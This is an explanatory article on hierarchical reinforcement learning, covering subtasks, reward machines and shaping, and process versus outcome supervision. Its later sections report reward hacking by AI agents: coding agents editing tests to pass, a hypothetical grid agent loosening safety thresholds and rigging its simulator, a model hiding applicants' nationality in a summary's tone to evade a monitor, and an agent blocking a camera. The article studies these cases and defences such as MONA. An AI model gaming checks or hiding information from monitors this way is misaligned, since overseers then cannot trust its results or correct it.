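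None of these experiments tested this directly by training a separate policy for each subtask and then changing the surroundings to see what each policy pursued. The agent with the coloured spheres comes closest because it had a reward for each step of a sequence, but it learned a single policy. Brown and Young's agents pursued two goals in separate stages of training, not as parts of one task. The o3 checkpoints were complete language models, and the Sokoban and maze agents had no list of subtasks. The claim that a checkpoint contains a failure therefore rests on how the mechanism works, and nobody in these studies measured how often it does so.

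Separate policies may also change which wrong goals are likely. If the mail policy always starts at the coffee machine and the mail room never moves, walking six squares east and four squares north earns as much reward as looking for the mail. A network that learns many subtasks sees more variety, which makes such a fixed route less useful, but according to *Physics of RL*, that variety can favour reasoning about reward. With a separate mail policy, the designer can at least start practice runs anywhere in the building and move the mail room between runs, without waiting for the robot to fetch coffee first.

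## What decomposition gains and costs in learning

Besides letting the robot practise the mail trip on its own, subtasks can speed up learning by bringing rewards closer to the actions that lead to them. Suppose the coffee-and-mail robot uses Q-learning, starts with every estimate at 0, and gets its only reward on step 20. The first delivery changes only the estimate for the last step. If the robot repeats the route, the second delivery changes the estimate for the step before that, and the estimate for the first step doesn't change until the twentieth delivery. A higher policy that chooses among three ready-made options needs only three deliveries to update its first choice, because each option counts as one long action. If the robot is still learning the options, each from its own reward for finishing, the same runs train all three at once, and updates reach the first step of the longest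 trip, eight steps to the mail room, after eight runs.

Options also change how the robot explores. In a long corridor, a robot that steps left or right at random takes 400 steps on average to get 20 squares from its start, while one that picks a direction and keeps going takes 20. Klissarov and colleagues write that hierarchy can also help exploration because subgoals can be easier to reach than the final goal, and because the agent can search over a few large choices instead of many small ones. They warn, however, that badly matched options can make exploration much worse. For example, if every option ends at a doorway, the robot may hardly ever visit the middle of a room.

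### The taxi and its tables

Dietterich (2008), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, shows that subtasks can also reduce how much an agent has to learn. The method dates from the late 1990s, and its example is a taxi on a 5-by-5 grid with four marked squares. A passenger waits at one of these squares and wants to go to one of the four. The taxi can move in four directions, pick up the passenger or put the passenger down. The reward is -1 for each action, 20 for a delivery and -10 for trying to pick up or put down in the wrong place. There are 500 states, from 25 taxi positions, five passenger locations (including the taxi) and four destinations.

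Dietterich divides the job into getting the passenger and delivering the passenger. Both use a third subtask, driving to a marked square. The agent stores its values in pieces. V(a, s) is the expected reward while a subtask or single action a runs from state s, and C(i, s, a) is the expected reward for completing the larger subtask i after a has finished. The value of choosing a within i is then

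$$Q(i,s,a) = V(a,s) + C(i,s,a)$$

Suppose the taxi is one move from the passenger, whose destination is seven moves from the pick-up point. The value of the whole job is 10, which is the sum of −1 for the move to the passenger, 0 for the rest of that drive, −1 for the pick-up, and 12 for the delivery. The 12 is the reward of 20 for delivering the passenger minus 8 for the seven moves and the drop-off.

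| What the agent learns | Values to store |
|---|---|
| One policy for the whole job | 3,000 |
| Subtasks that each use the full state | 14,000 |
| Subtasks that each use only the details they need | 632 |

Splitting the job into subtasks makes the tables more than four times as large if each subtask keeps every detail of the state, because the agent needs values for every subtask in every state. Ignoring irrelevant details makes the tables smaller. The route to a marked square doesn't depend on where the passenger is or wants to go, so the driving subtask needs 400 values instead of 8,000. To value what follows "get the passenger", the agent needs only 16 numbers, one for each pair of pick-up point and destination. This second reduction disappears with discounting, because the length of the trip to the passenger then affects the value of the later reward.

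In Dietterich's experiment, the taxi sometimes slipped sideways, and 30% of passengers changed their destination just after setting off. All the hierarchical learners did better than ordinary Q-learning at first, since they never tried to drop off a passenger mid-drive. But the version that used the full state in every subtask took longer than Q-learning to converge. The version that ignored irrelevant details reached the best policy its hierarchy allowed after about 40,000 steps, and Q-learning took roughly twice as long to reach that level. Dietterich tuned the settings separately for each method, so the gap is unlikely to come from poor tuning of Q-learning.

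### Reusing a plan

In planning, the savings can be much larger. In the repeated taxi job from *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*, the search tree shrank from 3³⁰ leaves to 4¹⁰ when the agent could choose the whole three-part plan as a single action.

The whole saving comes from the shorter tree. Adding a fourth choice makes the tree wider, and if the search were still 30 decisions deep, it would have 4³⁰ leaves, about 5,600 times as many as with three choices. The agent could also search with only the ready-made plan, which leaves a single branch, but Ringstrom and Schrater point out that such a search might miss the solution to other problems.

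Some of this work also carries over to new surroundings. Ringstrom and Schrater's method can solve the ordering rules separately from the floor plan by assuming the agent can complete any subtask at will. If a branch of the plan can't complete the task even under this assumption, it can't do so in any building, so the planner can drop it without checking routes.

Examples like these show how hierarchy could help, but not which effect matters most. In a 2019 study of simulated robot tasks, Ofir Nachum and colleagues attributed most of the benefit to better exploration. Ordinary agents achieved competitive results with simpler exploration methods inspired by hierarchy. In their 2025 overview, Klissarov and colleagues list several benefits without singling one out as the main cause: exploration, working out which decisions led to a reward, and reusing skills in new situations. They add that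 options help with planning, because a model that predicts the result of a whole option needs fewer predictions to cover the same stretch of time, so fewer errors build up. They say hierarchical agents typically learn from less experience but reach somewhat lower final performance.

### The nearest door

Performance can be worse because the hierarchy rules out the best behaviour, or because the agent solves each subtask without regard to what comes next. To distinguish these causes, Dietterich calls a policy hierarchically optimal if it has the highest value of any policy that fits the hierarchy, and recursively optimal if each subtask's policy is the best for that subtask, given the policies of the subtasks below it.

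Suppose a robot has to leave a room and reach a goal outside, and each step gives a reward of -1. Door A is 3 steps away, with 10 more to the goal. Door B is 5 steps away, with 4 more to the goal. A service hatch would get the robot to the goal in 7 steps, but the designer's "leave the room" subtask excludes it.

| Kind of policy | Way out | Steps to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Recursively optimal | Door A | 3 + 10 = 13 |
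| Hierarchically optimal | Door B | 5 + 4 = 9 |
| Best without the hierarchy | Hatch | 7 |

An agent trained only to leave the room takes door A, which is 3 steps away, instead of door B, which is 5. The designer can correct this by adding a reward of −10 for leaving by door A and −4 for leaving by door B. With a reward of −1 per step, the totals are −13 and −9, so the agent takes door B. But to choose these numbers, the designer has to know how far each door is from the goal, which the agent was supposed to learn. Dietterich describes an algorithm by Thomas Dean and Shieh-Hong Lin that starts with guesses and corrects them, but it has to solve the problem repeatedly and isn't always faster than learning without subtasks.

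The reason to accept recursive optimality is that subtask policies can be reused. A policy that leaves the room by the nearest door works whatever the robot has to do next, whereas one that picks the best door for a particular goal may be wrong for another. In Abel and Ho's example of the rat and the cheeses, too, the best behaviour for each part doesn't combine into the best behaviour for the whole.

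The problem arises when a subtask can end in more than one state. Dietterich suggests that earlier researchers missed it because each of their subtasks could end in only one. For a robot, even "reach this point" has many end states, since the robot can arrive at different speeds.

Toro Icarte and colleagues measured the effect by comparing two methods of learning from a reward machine. One learns a separate option for each transition between machine states. The other learns a single policy for the whole task. After every move, it also calculates what the machine would have done from each of its other states, and learns from those imagined experiences. For example, if the robot enters the office without coffee, it also learns how to reach the office once it has coffee.

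The options usually learned faster at first but settled on worse policies. In the office, an option for getting coffee heads for the nearest machine, even when another machine would make the whole errand shorter. The single policy reached the best result in all but one of the experiments.

The difference was especially clear with a simulated cheetah-like robot that had to run back and forth between two points for 1,000 steps. With a single policy, the robot learned to slow down before each point to turn quickly, and it completed about nine laps. With options, it ran at full speed until it reached each point, overshot it, and completed about six laps. An ordinary learner that did not use the reward machine's structure performed no better than random after 30 million steps.

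The result reversed when the robot had to pass five points in a line. In that case, running as fast as possible to the next point is close to the best behaviour for the whole task. The options reached the last point in under 90 steps, while the single policy reached it in 120 steps on some runs and was unreliable. Both methods need more computation per move than ordinary learning, because they update several estimates at once.

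These experiments suggest that an agent can get much of the benefit of knowing the subtasks without learning a separate option for each. They also fit Klissarov and colleagues' view that a hierarchy's value depends on how well it matches the problem.

An agent can also learn with a hierarchy and then stop following it strictly. Dietterich let the taxi run its subtasks for up to 500 steps before reconsidering the whole plan, and cut this limit by 10 after each run until the taxi reconsidered at every step. The taxi could then respond as soon as a passenger changed destination. Its performance dropped because it entered situations it hadn't learned about, then recovered and reached the best possible level. This worked only if the taxi began reconsidering its plan while still exploring.

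### When a bonus is worth more than the task

Designers often pay a bonus for each finished subtask, and an agent may collect the bonus instead of doing the job. Suppose the robot gets 1 for picking up coffee, can put the cup back, and can pick it up again two steps later. With γ = 0.9, repeating this forever is worth

$$1 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.81} \approx 5.26$$

If the robot instead picks up the coffee once and delivers it on step 7 for a reward of 1, its return is 1 + 0.9⁶ ≈ 1.53. The delivery reward would have to be more than 8 for finishing the errand to give a higher return than the loop.

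A reward machine that gives a reward only for the first pick-up removes the loop, but the bonus can still distort the robot's choices. Suppose the robot can pick up coffee at one machine on step 2 and deliver it on step 20, or pick it up at another on step 6 and deliver it on step 12. The second machine gives a higher discounted return from delivery alone (0.314 against 0.135), but a bonus of 1 for the pick-up makes the first better (1.035 against 0.904). As with the doors, the robot goes to the nearest machine, even though here the designer has trained a single policy on the whole errand.

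The score-based bonuses that leave the marathon runner's goal unchanged also remove this loop. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published the method in 1999. They call a state's score its potential, Φ, so a move from s to s′ earns γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). For the robot, let Φ be 1 while it holds coffee and 0 otherwise. Picking up the coffee then earns 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, and putting it back earns 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1. The second bonus arrives one step later, so a full loop is worth

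$$0.9 + 0.9 \times (-1) = 0$$

The same cancellation happens on any route. Over n steps, the bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^n\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0)$$

because each state's potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except at the two ends. If every final state has a potential of 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and it is the same for every policy. On a run that never ends, the other term shrinks to nothing. The rule about final states applies to failures as well as successes, so a designer can't use potentials to mark a broken plant as worse than a delivery.

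Toro Icarte and colleagues calculate potentials automatically by treating the reward machine as a small decision problem. The resulting bonuses can reward bad behavior without changing how it ranks against good behavior. In their version of the coffee errand, with γ = 0.9, the robot earns 0.09 for each step it wanders without coffee and 0.9 for breaking a decoration at that stage. Wandering forever is therefore worth 0.09/(1 − 0.9) = 0.9, the same as breaking a decoration immediately. Both were worth 0 without the bonuses, and the value of delivering the coffee on step 20 also rises by 0.9, from 0.135 to 1.035.

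The proof shows that the bonuses don't change the best policy, but not that they speed up learning. In the gridworlds, the bonuses helped ordinary Q-learning and the single-policy method, but they made the options learn less well. They didn't help in the environments with continuous states.

A rough plan can also guide an agent without restricting it. In *Learning with Expert Abstractions for Efficient Multi-Task Continuous Control* (Jewett and Saisubramanian, 2025), an expert supplies a simplified map of the environment, such as a grid with keys and doors. A planner finds the best path on the map and gives the agent the next step as a subgoal. The potentials also come from the map, so the agent earns a bonus for progress along the plan. The agent still sees its full state and can depart from the plan. Jewett and Saisubramanian prove that a learning algorithm that would normally find the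 best policy still finds it with the subgoals, even if the map is poor.

A good map still matters in practice. The method was tested on mazes, locked doors and deliveries that took hundreds of steps, with results averaged over five training runs. With a detailed grid, agents using the method consistently had the highest success rates and needed less experience. With a coarser map that recorded only rooms and nearby objects, they learned the locked-door task efficiently but did poorly in single-room mazes, where the map gave them almost no guidance.

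### Goals that no amount of practice is sure to teach

Even when a goal is specified correctly and has no misleading bonuses, there may be no guarantee that an agent can learn it. For discounted rewards, some algorithms guarantee that the agent will probably have a policy whose value is close to the best after a number of steps that depends on the size of the environment, the discount factor and the accuracy required. Cambridge Yang, Michael Littman and Michael Carbin proved in 2021 that for most formulas in linear temporal logic, no algorithm can offer a comparable guarantee.

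For example, suppose the robot's goal is "eventually coffee", and it can wait at either of two hatches. At one, each step has a one-in-a-million chance of producing coffee. The other never produces any. If the robot waits indefinitely, it succeeds with probability 1 at the first hatch and 0 at the second. But a robot that watches each hatch for 10,000 steps has a 99% chance of seeing no coffee at either, in which case it would have to guess. Watching longer doesn't solve the problem in general, because the chance could be one in a trillion.

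Guarantees are possible only for formulas that a fixed number of steps can always show to be true or false, such as "coffee within 1,000 steps". With that deadline, the first hatch succeeds only 0.1% of the time, so choosing the wrong hatch hardly matters. "Eventually coffee" doesn't qualify because no fixed number of steps can rule it out, although a finite run can confirm it.

Discounting avoids the difficulty by changing the goal. At γ = 0.99, waiting at the first hatch is worth about 0.0001, so a mistake again has little effect on the return. But suppose a third hatch has a 1% chance of producing coffee on the first step and then closes for good. It is worth 0.01, so an agent maximizing discounted reward would choose it over the first hatch, even though the first is certain to produce coffee eventually and so better satisfies the formula.

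Extra knowledge can also help. If the designer knows that every working hatch produces coffee at least 1% of the time, the robot can watch each hatch for 1,000 steps and be almost certain which ones work. The difficulty therefore comes from guaranteeing something about an unlimited future, not from dividing a task into parts. A designer who compiles the coffee-and-mail errand into a reward machine with discounting avoids this difficulty.

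### Supplying the subtasks

Subtask definitions that seem natural can fail. In Dietterich's example, a robot has to reach a goal in the right-hand of two rooms. A programmer might decide that each room's subtask succeeds when the robot leaves that room, and that the right-hand room's subtask also succeeds when the robot reaches the goal. Unless the robot starts near the goal, it goes back and forth between the rooms forever, because leaving the right-hand room is quicker than reaching the goal. The programmer can fix this by counting only the goal as success in the right-hand room, but Dietterich warns that such errors can be hard to avoid in more complex problems.

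Some rewards also don't belong to a single subtask. Suppose the taxi loses 20 points if it runs out of fuel. The best route to a marked square shouldn't depend on the fuel level, but without the fuel level, the driving subtask's values can't predict the penalty. Dietterich has the designer split the reward by hand and assign the fuel penalty to the top-level policy, which decides when to refuel.

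Simplified maps can have similar errors. Jewett and Saisubramanian found that a simple grid could hide which side of a locked door the agent was on, so the planner would set a subgoal that the agent couldn't reach. They corrected this by assigning the space on each side of the door to the neighbouring square.

Software can instead infer the structure, in the form of an automaton, from records of past runs. According to *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Automatically Learning to Compose Subtasks*, finding an exact automaton this way is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient method for the general case. If the agent has explored too little, the automaton may also be wrong or incomplete, and learning may then fail. The paper's system doesn't build an automaton. The designer supplies only a set of subtasks and a labelling function, and the higher-level policy learns a useful order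 for the subtasks from the reward.

*Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (Dewidar and Umili, 2025) presents a method that also learns the labelling function. One neural network assigns each observation to a symbol, and a second set of learned numbers determines how the symbols change the machine's state. Dewidar and Umili train both parts to predict the rewards that the agent received. In navigation tasks with either coordinates or images as input, these agents generally did better than agents that used a standard network for remembering past observations. The advantage was clearest when the task included items to avoid, because mistakes then brought an immediate penalty.

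Their experiments still gave the system the correct number of symbols, which a designer often wouldn't know. The learned symbols also have no names, so a person would have to work out whether symbol 3 stands for coffee, the corner where the coffee machine is, or something else that predicts reward equally well.

Detection errors build up because a reward machine's state depends on the detector's past reports. Suppose the detector wrongly reports coffee on 1% of steps. A trained robot that takes six steps to reach the coffee machine has about a 5% chance of a false report on the way. Early in training, when the robot may wander for 500 steps before finding any coffee, the chance is over 99%. The reward machine would then switch to the mail subtask, and the robot would get little useful practice at fetching coffee.

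Even if a system finds good subtasks, discovering them can take more experience and computation than solving the task without them. Klissarov and colleagues call this a common pitfall. Suppose discovery takes 200,000 steps and then cuts the time to learn each task from 80,000 steps to 40,000. The agent has to learn five tasks before it has saved as many steps as discovery took. Existing data or a language model that can suggest plausible subtasks can reduce the initial search.

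### Learning to choose among changing skills

A higher policy also has to learn which options to use while the options are changing. Suppose the robot can fetch mail from an east room or a west room. Early in training, the east option succeeds on 10% of attempts and the west on 30%, so the higher policy learns to choose west. With practice, the east option would reach 95% and the west 80%, but the higher policy's estimates are based on how the options performed earlier. If options learn only when the higher policy chooses them, the east option may never get enough practice to reach 95%.

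One remedy is to train every option on every step, whichever one is in control. Toro Icarte and colleagues do this with their options, and *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Automatically Learning to Compose Subtasks* does the same with its subtasks. The robot's east option then improves whenever the robot passes through the right part of the building, though the higher policy must still select that option occasionally to learn that it has improved.

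Dietterich's proof that the taxi's learning method converges works from the bottom of the hierarchy up. The values of single actions converge first, then those of the subtasks that use them, then those of the top level. The proof requires the agent to keep trying every available choice and to break ties in a fixed order. Without a fixed order, an option for getting coffee could keep switching between two equally close machines. It would be equally good at getting coffee each time but would leave the robot in different places, so the value of what comes next would keep changing.

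Designers can also train the skills first and freeze them, as Ahuja and colleagues did with their low-level agent. The higher policy then learns with a stable set of skills, but it has to work around any that the low-level agent never learned well.

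## Supervising subtasks or supervising outcomes

Subtasks can also help the people who supervise an agent by letting them judge its intermediate steps (process supervision) rather than only its final result (outcome supervision). Someone who can't tell whether a long engineering design is sound may still be able to check each calculation in it. Checking steps also locates mistakes. If a twenty-step solution ends in a wrong answer, an outcome score shows only that the agent went wrong somewhere, but step scores can show that it first went wrong at step 7.

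*The spectrum* (2022), by the research organisation Ought, is an early argument for process supervision. Ought points out that people already trust some work because they understand how it fits together. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its plan and modules well, not because they had watched similar telescopes unfold in space. Process supervision can also work when results arrive too late to train on, as with a vaccine's effects over thirty years. If the agent isn't trained on an outcome measure, training also gives it no incentive to game one.

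To get these benefits, a designer has to break a long job into short tasks that each make sense alone, then collect human demonstrations and feedback for those tasks. Ought's example is a literature review on whether iron supplements would help a particular person. The tasks include searching for papers, checking whether a paper describes a randomised trial, and summarising those that do. A person can check the work on any of these tasks without redoing the whole review.

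### Acceptable parts and an acceptable whole

This argument's weak premise is that acceptable parts make an acceptable whole. Checking one part covers only what that part does alone, but the result also depends on the order of the parts, how often the agent uses each one, and what they do together. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (Mai, Kaczér et al., 2025) gives the example of an agent that books a restaurant for a group. Asking people what they like, finding a place that suits everyone and booking a table are all harmless subtasks. But the agent does the job badly if it books every restaurant anyone mentions and only then looks for one that suits everyone.

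Errors that the checker misses also add up, even when the parts fit together well. If a job has 100 parts and each has an independent 1% chance of containing a missed error, the whole job has only a 37% chance of containing none.

Mai and colleagues want to train a planner that splits hard tasks into subtasks that a human-level AI can solve and judge, then combines the solutions. People would keep updating the human-level AI as their values change. The scheme relies on the hypothesis that a planner trained on acceptable parts will learn to combine them acceptably. They suggest three ways to make this more likely: allowing only simple structures such as sequences, keeping the subtasks from becoming so small that all the difficulty moves into combining the solutions, and having the judge read a summary of the whole solution. They haven't tested the hypothesis, which the project's page, *Scalable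 Oversight by Learning to Decompose Tasks*, still presents as an open question.

The proposed reward adds the judge's scores for the parts to a score for the correctness of the whole solution. If the judge's scores are positive, a planner can earn more by splitting the same work into more pieces, much as a robot can collect a coffee bonus repeatedly. Averaging the judge's scores instead of summing them would remove that incentive, but the average wouldn't show whether the parts fit together.

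### Feedback with a size limit

In *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Yan and Lipton (2024) prove that feedback on parts is enough in a simplified setting. They assume that people can give reliable feedback only on pieces of work below a certain size. In their example, a high-level policy chooses the arguments of an essay, and low-level policies write them out. Suppose an essay has 10 arguments of 100 words each. People can judge up to 100 words of text or an outline of 10 arguments, but not all 1,000 words at once.

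Each high-level choice names a goal state that the low-level policy should reach, such as the essay so far with a particular argument added. Yan and Lipton assume that a function g supplies these goals and that, for every goal, some low-level policy reaches it with certainty. They then give the low-level policy the reward

$$r_l(s',a') = r(s',a') + \kappa\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{last step, and } s' = g(s,a)]$$

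Here r(s′, a′) is the human score for one step, between 0 and 1, and the second term is a bonus κ for ending in the goal state. The bonus is at least twice the number of steps in the whole job, so for the essay it is at least 2,000. The human scores within one argument add up to at most 100. If the low-level policy becomes 5 percentage points more likely to miss the goal, it therefore loses at least as much expected reward as it could gain from those scores.

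A bonus this large would keep a robot from leaving a room by the nearest door when another door is better for the rest of the job. The high-level policy would choose the door, and the bonus would make the low-level policy use it.

Their main guarantee concerns regret, the total amount by which an agent's runs fall short of the best possible policy during learning. With high probability, the regret over K runs satisfies

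$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(V^{*}-V^{\pi_k}\big)\ \le\ \tilde O\Big(\sum_{\text{subtasks}}\big[\,\text{regret in the subtask} + H_hH_l\sqrt{N}\,\big]\Big)$$

where H_h is the number of subtasks in a run, H_l is the number of steps in each, and N is how often the agent has tried a given subtask. The symbol Õ hides constants and logarithms. The shortfalls of the subtasks add up instead of multiplying. With a standard learning algorithm, the average shortfall per run shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, so a hundred times as many runs reduce it about tenfold. People only need to score the low-level work, and nobody has to read a whole essay.

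This changes if people can only say which of two pieces is better. A reader might rank two versions of an argument about cost and two versions of an argument about safety. Those rankings don't show whether the essay should argue from cost or from safety. Yan and Lipton prove that, in some environments, no amount of ranking within subtasks can fix this, so people must also compare outlines. The reader can judge an outline by how well the current low-level policies would write it, or by how good it would be if they wrote it perfectly:

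| What people compare | How the error shrinks with the number of low-level comparisons N | Extra comparisons needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces, and outlines as the agent would write them now | 1/N^(1/2) | 4 times as many |
| Pieces, and outlines as if written perfectly | 1/N^(1/4) | 16 times as many |
| Pieces only, in cases where that is enough | 1/N^(1/2) | 4 times as many |

When people compare outlines, a further error shrinks with the square root of the number of outlines compared. It is easier for readers to imagine each outline written up perfectly, because they don't have to keep track of how good the agent currently is, but this gives the learner misleading data until the low-level policies improve. These results also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

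The guarantees compare the agent only with the best policy that follows the chosen goals. If those goals lead to dull essays, the agent learns to write the best essay they allow, which will still be dull. Yan and Lipton show that an agent can choose among several candidate goal functions, but someone still has to include a good one among them.

A deeper limitation is that the model assumes away much of the part-to-whole problem. It treats an essay's value as the sum of the scores for its steps, so any harm in the whole must show up in the score of at least one step. A step's score can depend on the essay so far, so a reader could mark down an argument that contradicts an earlier one, but only if they know what the earlier part said. The size limit restricts the length of the piece but not how much context a person needs to judge it.

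### Gaming the outcome

Supervising outcomes avoids the part-to-whole problem because the judge evaluates the whole. Its main weakness is reward hacking, where an agent scores well in a way the designer didn't intend. Coding agents provide clear examples because they can often access and change the software tests used to measure their outcomes. The ImpossibleBench benchmark consists of programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions. A model can pass only by breaking the instructions, for example by editing the tests, and frontier models have done so. The experiments on o3's beliefs about its grader suggest that reinforcement learning can also make a model more sensitive to whatever the grader rewards.

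Developers can usually fix a hack once they have seen it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that fixing hacks one at a time will fail for sufficiently capable agents, because there are too many possible failures to rule out in advance. They imagine a coding agent that runs the software for an energy grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds, then changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. Its score improves while the risk of a serious blackout grows.

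In their theorem, Marklund and colleagues compare two agents. The first has a policy that nobody has fitted to the world or to the designer's wishes. For example, a robot with an untrained network falls over and lies there. The second is extremely capable but maximises a reward unrelated to what the designer wants, so it may rearrange the world in ways that nobody would choose. They consider cases where the second agent does far more harm, and call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† between the two agents' performance levels.

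Let r* be the designer's true reward and r̂ the reward the agent maximises. Both depend only on outcomes. If the agent's performance is to stay at or above the threshold, then

$$I(r^*;\hat r)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{p}\;D\Big(V^{\dagger}\,\Big\|\,\bar V+\frac{\bar\sigma}{2}\Big)$$

The left side is the number of bits of information that r̂ contains about r*. V̄ and σ̄ are the average and the standard deviation of the true reward when a capable agent maximises an unrelated one. D measures how different two probabilities are:

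$$D(a\,\|\,b)=a\log_2\frac{a}{b}+(1-a)\log_2\frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

Finally, p measures how attainable outcomes are. For each outcome, there is some chance that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might be in, and p is the highest of these chances. If p is small, the designer can't describe just one good outcome, because the agent probably won't be able to reach it. The reward has to be, in effect, a list of about 1/p acceptable outcomes.

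The size of the requirement depends on both p and D. With a threshold of 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 equal to 0.01, D is about 2.33 bits. If p is one in a million, the designer must supply at least 2.33 million bits, or about 0.3 megabytes, which is no obstacle. Marklund and colleagues expect a far larger total in their coding example, where an outcome is a complete record of future prompts, data and logs. They suggest specifying one such outcome might take terabytes, and the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. But D grows very slowly as V̄ + σ̄/2 approaches 0. At the same threshold, D reaches one terabyte only when V̄ + σ̄/2 is about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion.

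The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about any other blackout. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by sorting outcomes into groups with the same reward, and p then applies to groups. If one of these groups were "the grid runs normally" and a capable agent could nearly always bring that about, p would be close to 1 and the minimum would drop to about D, which is 2.33 bits with the first set of numbers. They argue that grouping is unlikely to help this much, but their argument depends heavily on treating all the outcomes in a group as equally attainable. The theorem shows how a fixed objective could need an impossible amount of information, but it doesn't show that real objectives do.

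They also prove that some reward with very little information can still be useful if the agent optimises it only weakly and stays close to a harmless starting policy. The proof doesn't establish how weak the optimisation has to be. Another option is to keep updating the reward while the agent works, which the theorem doesn't cover.

The theorem can still apply when the goal is written as subtasks, because an outcome can be a whole sequence of observations. A reward machine that gives reward for detecting coffee, then mail, then a delivery still defines an objective about outcomes. The theorem doesn't cover rewards based directly on the agent's actions, such as a person's approval of a proposed step.

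### Training each step on approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method based on such approval. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning passes later rewards back to earlier steps. MONA instead trains each step only on

$$r_{\text{MONA}}(s,a) = r^{I}(s,a) + r^{A}(s,a)$$

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. An overseer of the coffee-and-mail robot would approve of a step towards the coffee machine because a delivery requires coffee. The robot's training on that step wouldn't depend on whether it later made the delivery.

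The method targets multi-step hacks, in which an early step sets up a reward that a later step collects. Scoring every step doesn't prevent these hacks if training still passes later rewards back to earlier steps, because the agent then learns steps that look good and also set up a high final score. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three environments. In the two that use language models, both methods received the same rewards.

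| Environment | The job | What ordinary training taught | What MONA taught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-driven development | A language model writes ten tests, then code to pass them | Repeat one trivial test and write code that passes only that | Write more varied tests and better code |
| Loan applications | A language model summarises an application without the applicant's nationality, then decides from the summary | Signal the nationality through the tone of the summary | Decide without using nationality |
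| Camera Dropbox | An agent on a grid pushes one box into a hole in view of a camera | Block the camera with a box, then push in both | Push in one box |

In the first environment, an automatic grader checked whether the tests were correct but not whether they covered the problem. For a task that asked for code to sort a list, the ordinarily trained model wrote the same test ten times, each with a list already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA model wrote code that sorted the list. Across ten training runs per method, MONA earned less measured reward but did better on hidden tests. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer at the start, to leave room for improvement, so these results don't show how often an ordinary coding model would learn the same trick.

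In the loan environment, the researchers made nationality predict the "right" decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. MONA reached about that level, and ordinary training exceeded it. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinary model's decisions changed but the MONA model's didn't. Given two applicants who were identical except that one was Welsh and the other English, the ordinary model summarised the same finances favourably for one and doubtfully for the other.

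A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality, and the ordinary model almost never triggered it. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues reversed the penalty by mistake, which rewarded mentions of nationality, but the model still expressed nationality only through tone. They think it was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training. The results are strong evidence that outcome rewards taught the model to use forbidden information, but weaker evidence that the monitor taught it to hide that information.

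*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports results from data that Farquhar and colleagues released for a neural-network version of Camera Dropbox. The ordinary agent hacked the reward in 91.5% of runs and did the intended task in 7.7%, while the MONA agent hacked the reward in none and did the intended task in 99.9%. In another test, Farquhar and colleagues started MONA training from an agent that always hacked, and it unlearned the behaviour, so MONA did more than keep the agent from discovering the trick.

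### What approval costs and what it misses

Training with MONA means giving up strategies that work for reasons the overseer can't see in advance. When AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have disapproved of it, so an agent trained on approval would be unlikely to learn it. In the loan environment, the agent trained with MONA scored 0.4 when 1 was possible, though the researchers wanted the lower score in that case.

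The loss in performance isn't always large. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA learns a policy at least as good as an expert's if approval equals the value of letting that expert finish the job, and the best policy if approval is perfect. They don't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they expected developers could spot and fix most hacks in those systems. They developed it for more capable agents whose hacks people might not notice.

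The overseer also has to judge the step without using its actual results. Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer in the loan environment with a frozen copy of a model, which read each summary and made a decision, and they trained the summary-writer on how well that decision scored. The hack returned, because the writer learned to steer the frozen model by hinting at nationality through tone. Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways to build approval, from an overseer who predicts whether a step would help them finish the job themselves to one who runs the whole job and scores the result, which is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

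Heath tested a kind of approval that people might be able to build in practice, replacing the perfect overseer in Camera Dropbox with simple classifiers that predict whether a step belongs to intended or hacking behaviour. The best agent never hacked, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that usually fails to push one box into the hole has little chance of pushing in two. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most settings only once. Longer training might produce a useful agent or bring the hack back.

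MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take one step. In the coding environment, the model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. An agent can also persuade the overseer that a step is better than it is. The remedy is to make steps small enough for the overseer to judge, so the size limit from Yan and Lipton's model applies here too. A hack can fit inside a step that is too large, but the overseer may not be able to see what a step is for if it is too small.

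*Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, an essay about an earlier version of the idea, describes a related difficulty. Imagine an employee who cares only about how the next email would look to the boss, not about whether the project succeeds. If the right email depends on details from months of work, the boss can recognise it only by learning those details, which in the worst case takes as much work as redoing the project. If an AI's supervisor checks only the current step, training favours steps that look good to someone who doesn't know the background. The essay therefore predicts that the method would make powerful systems much less capable.

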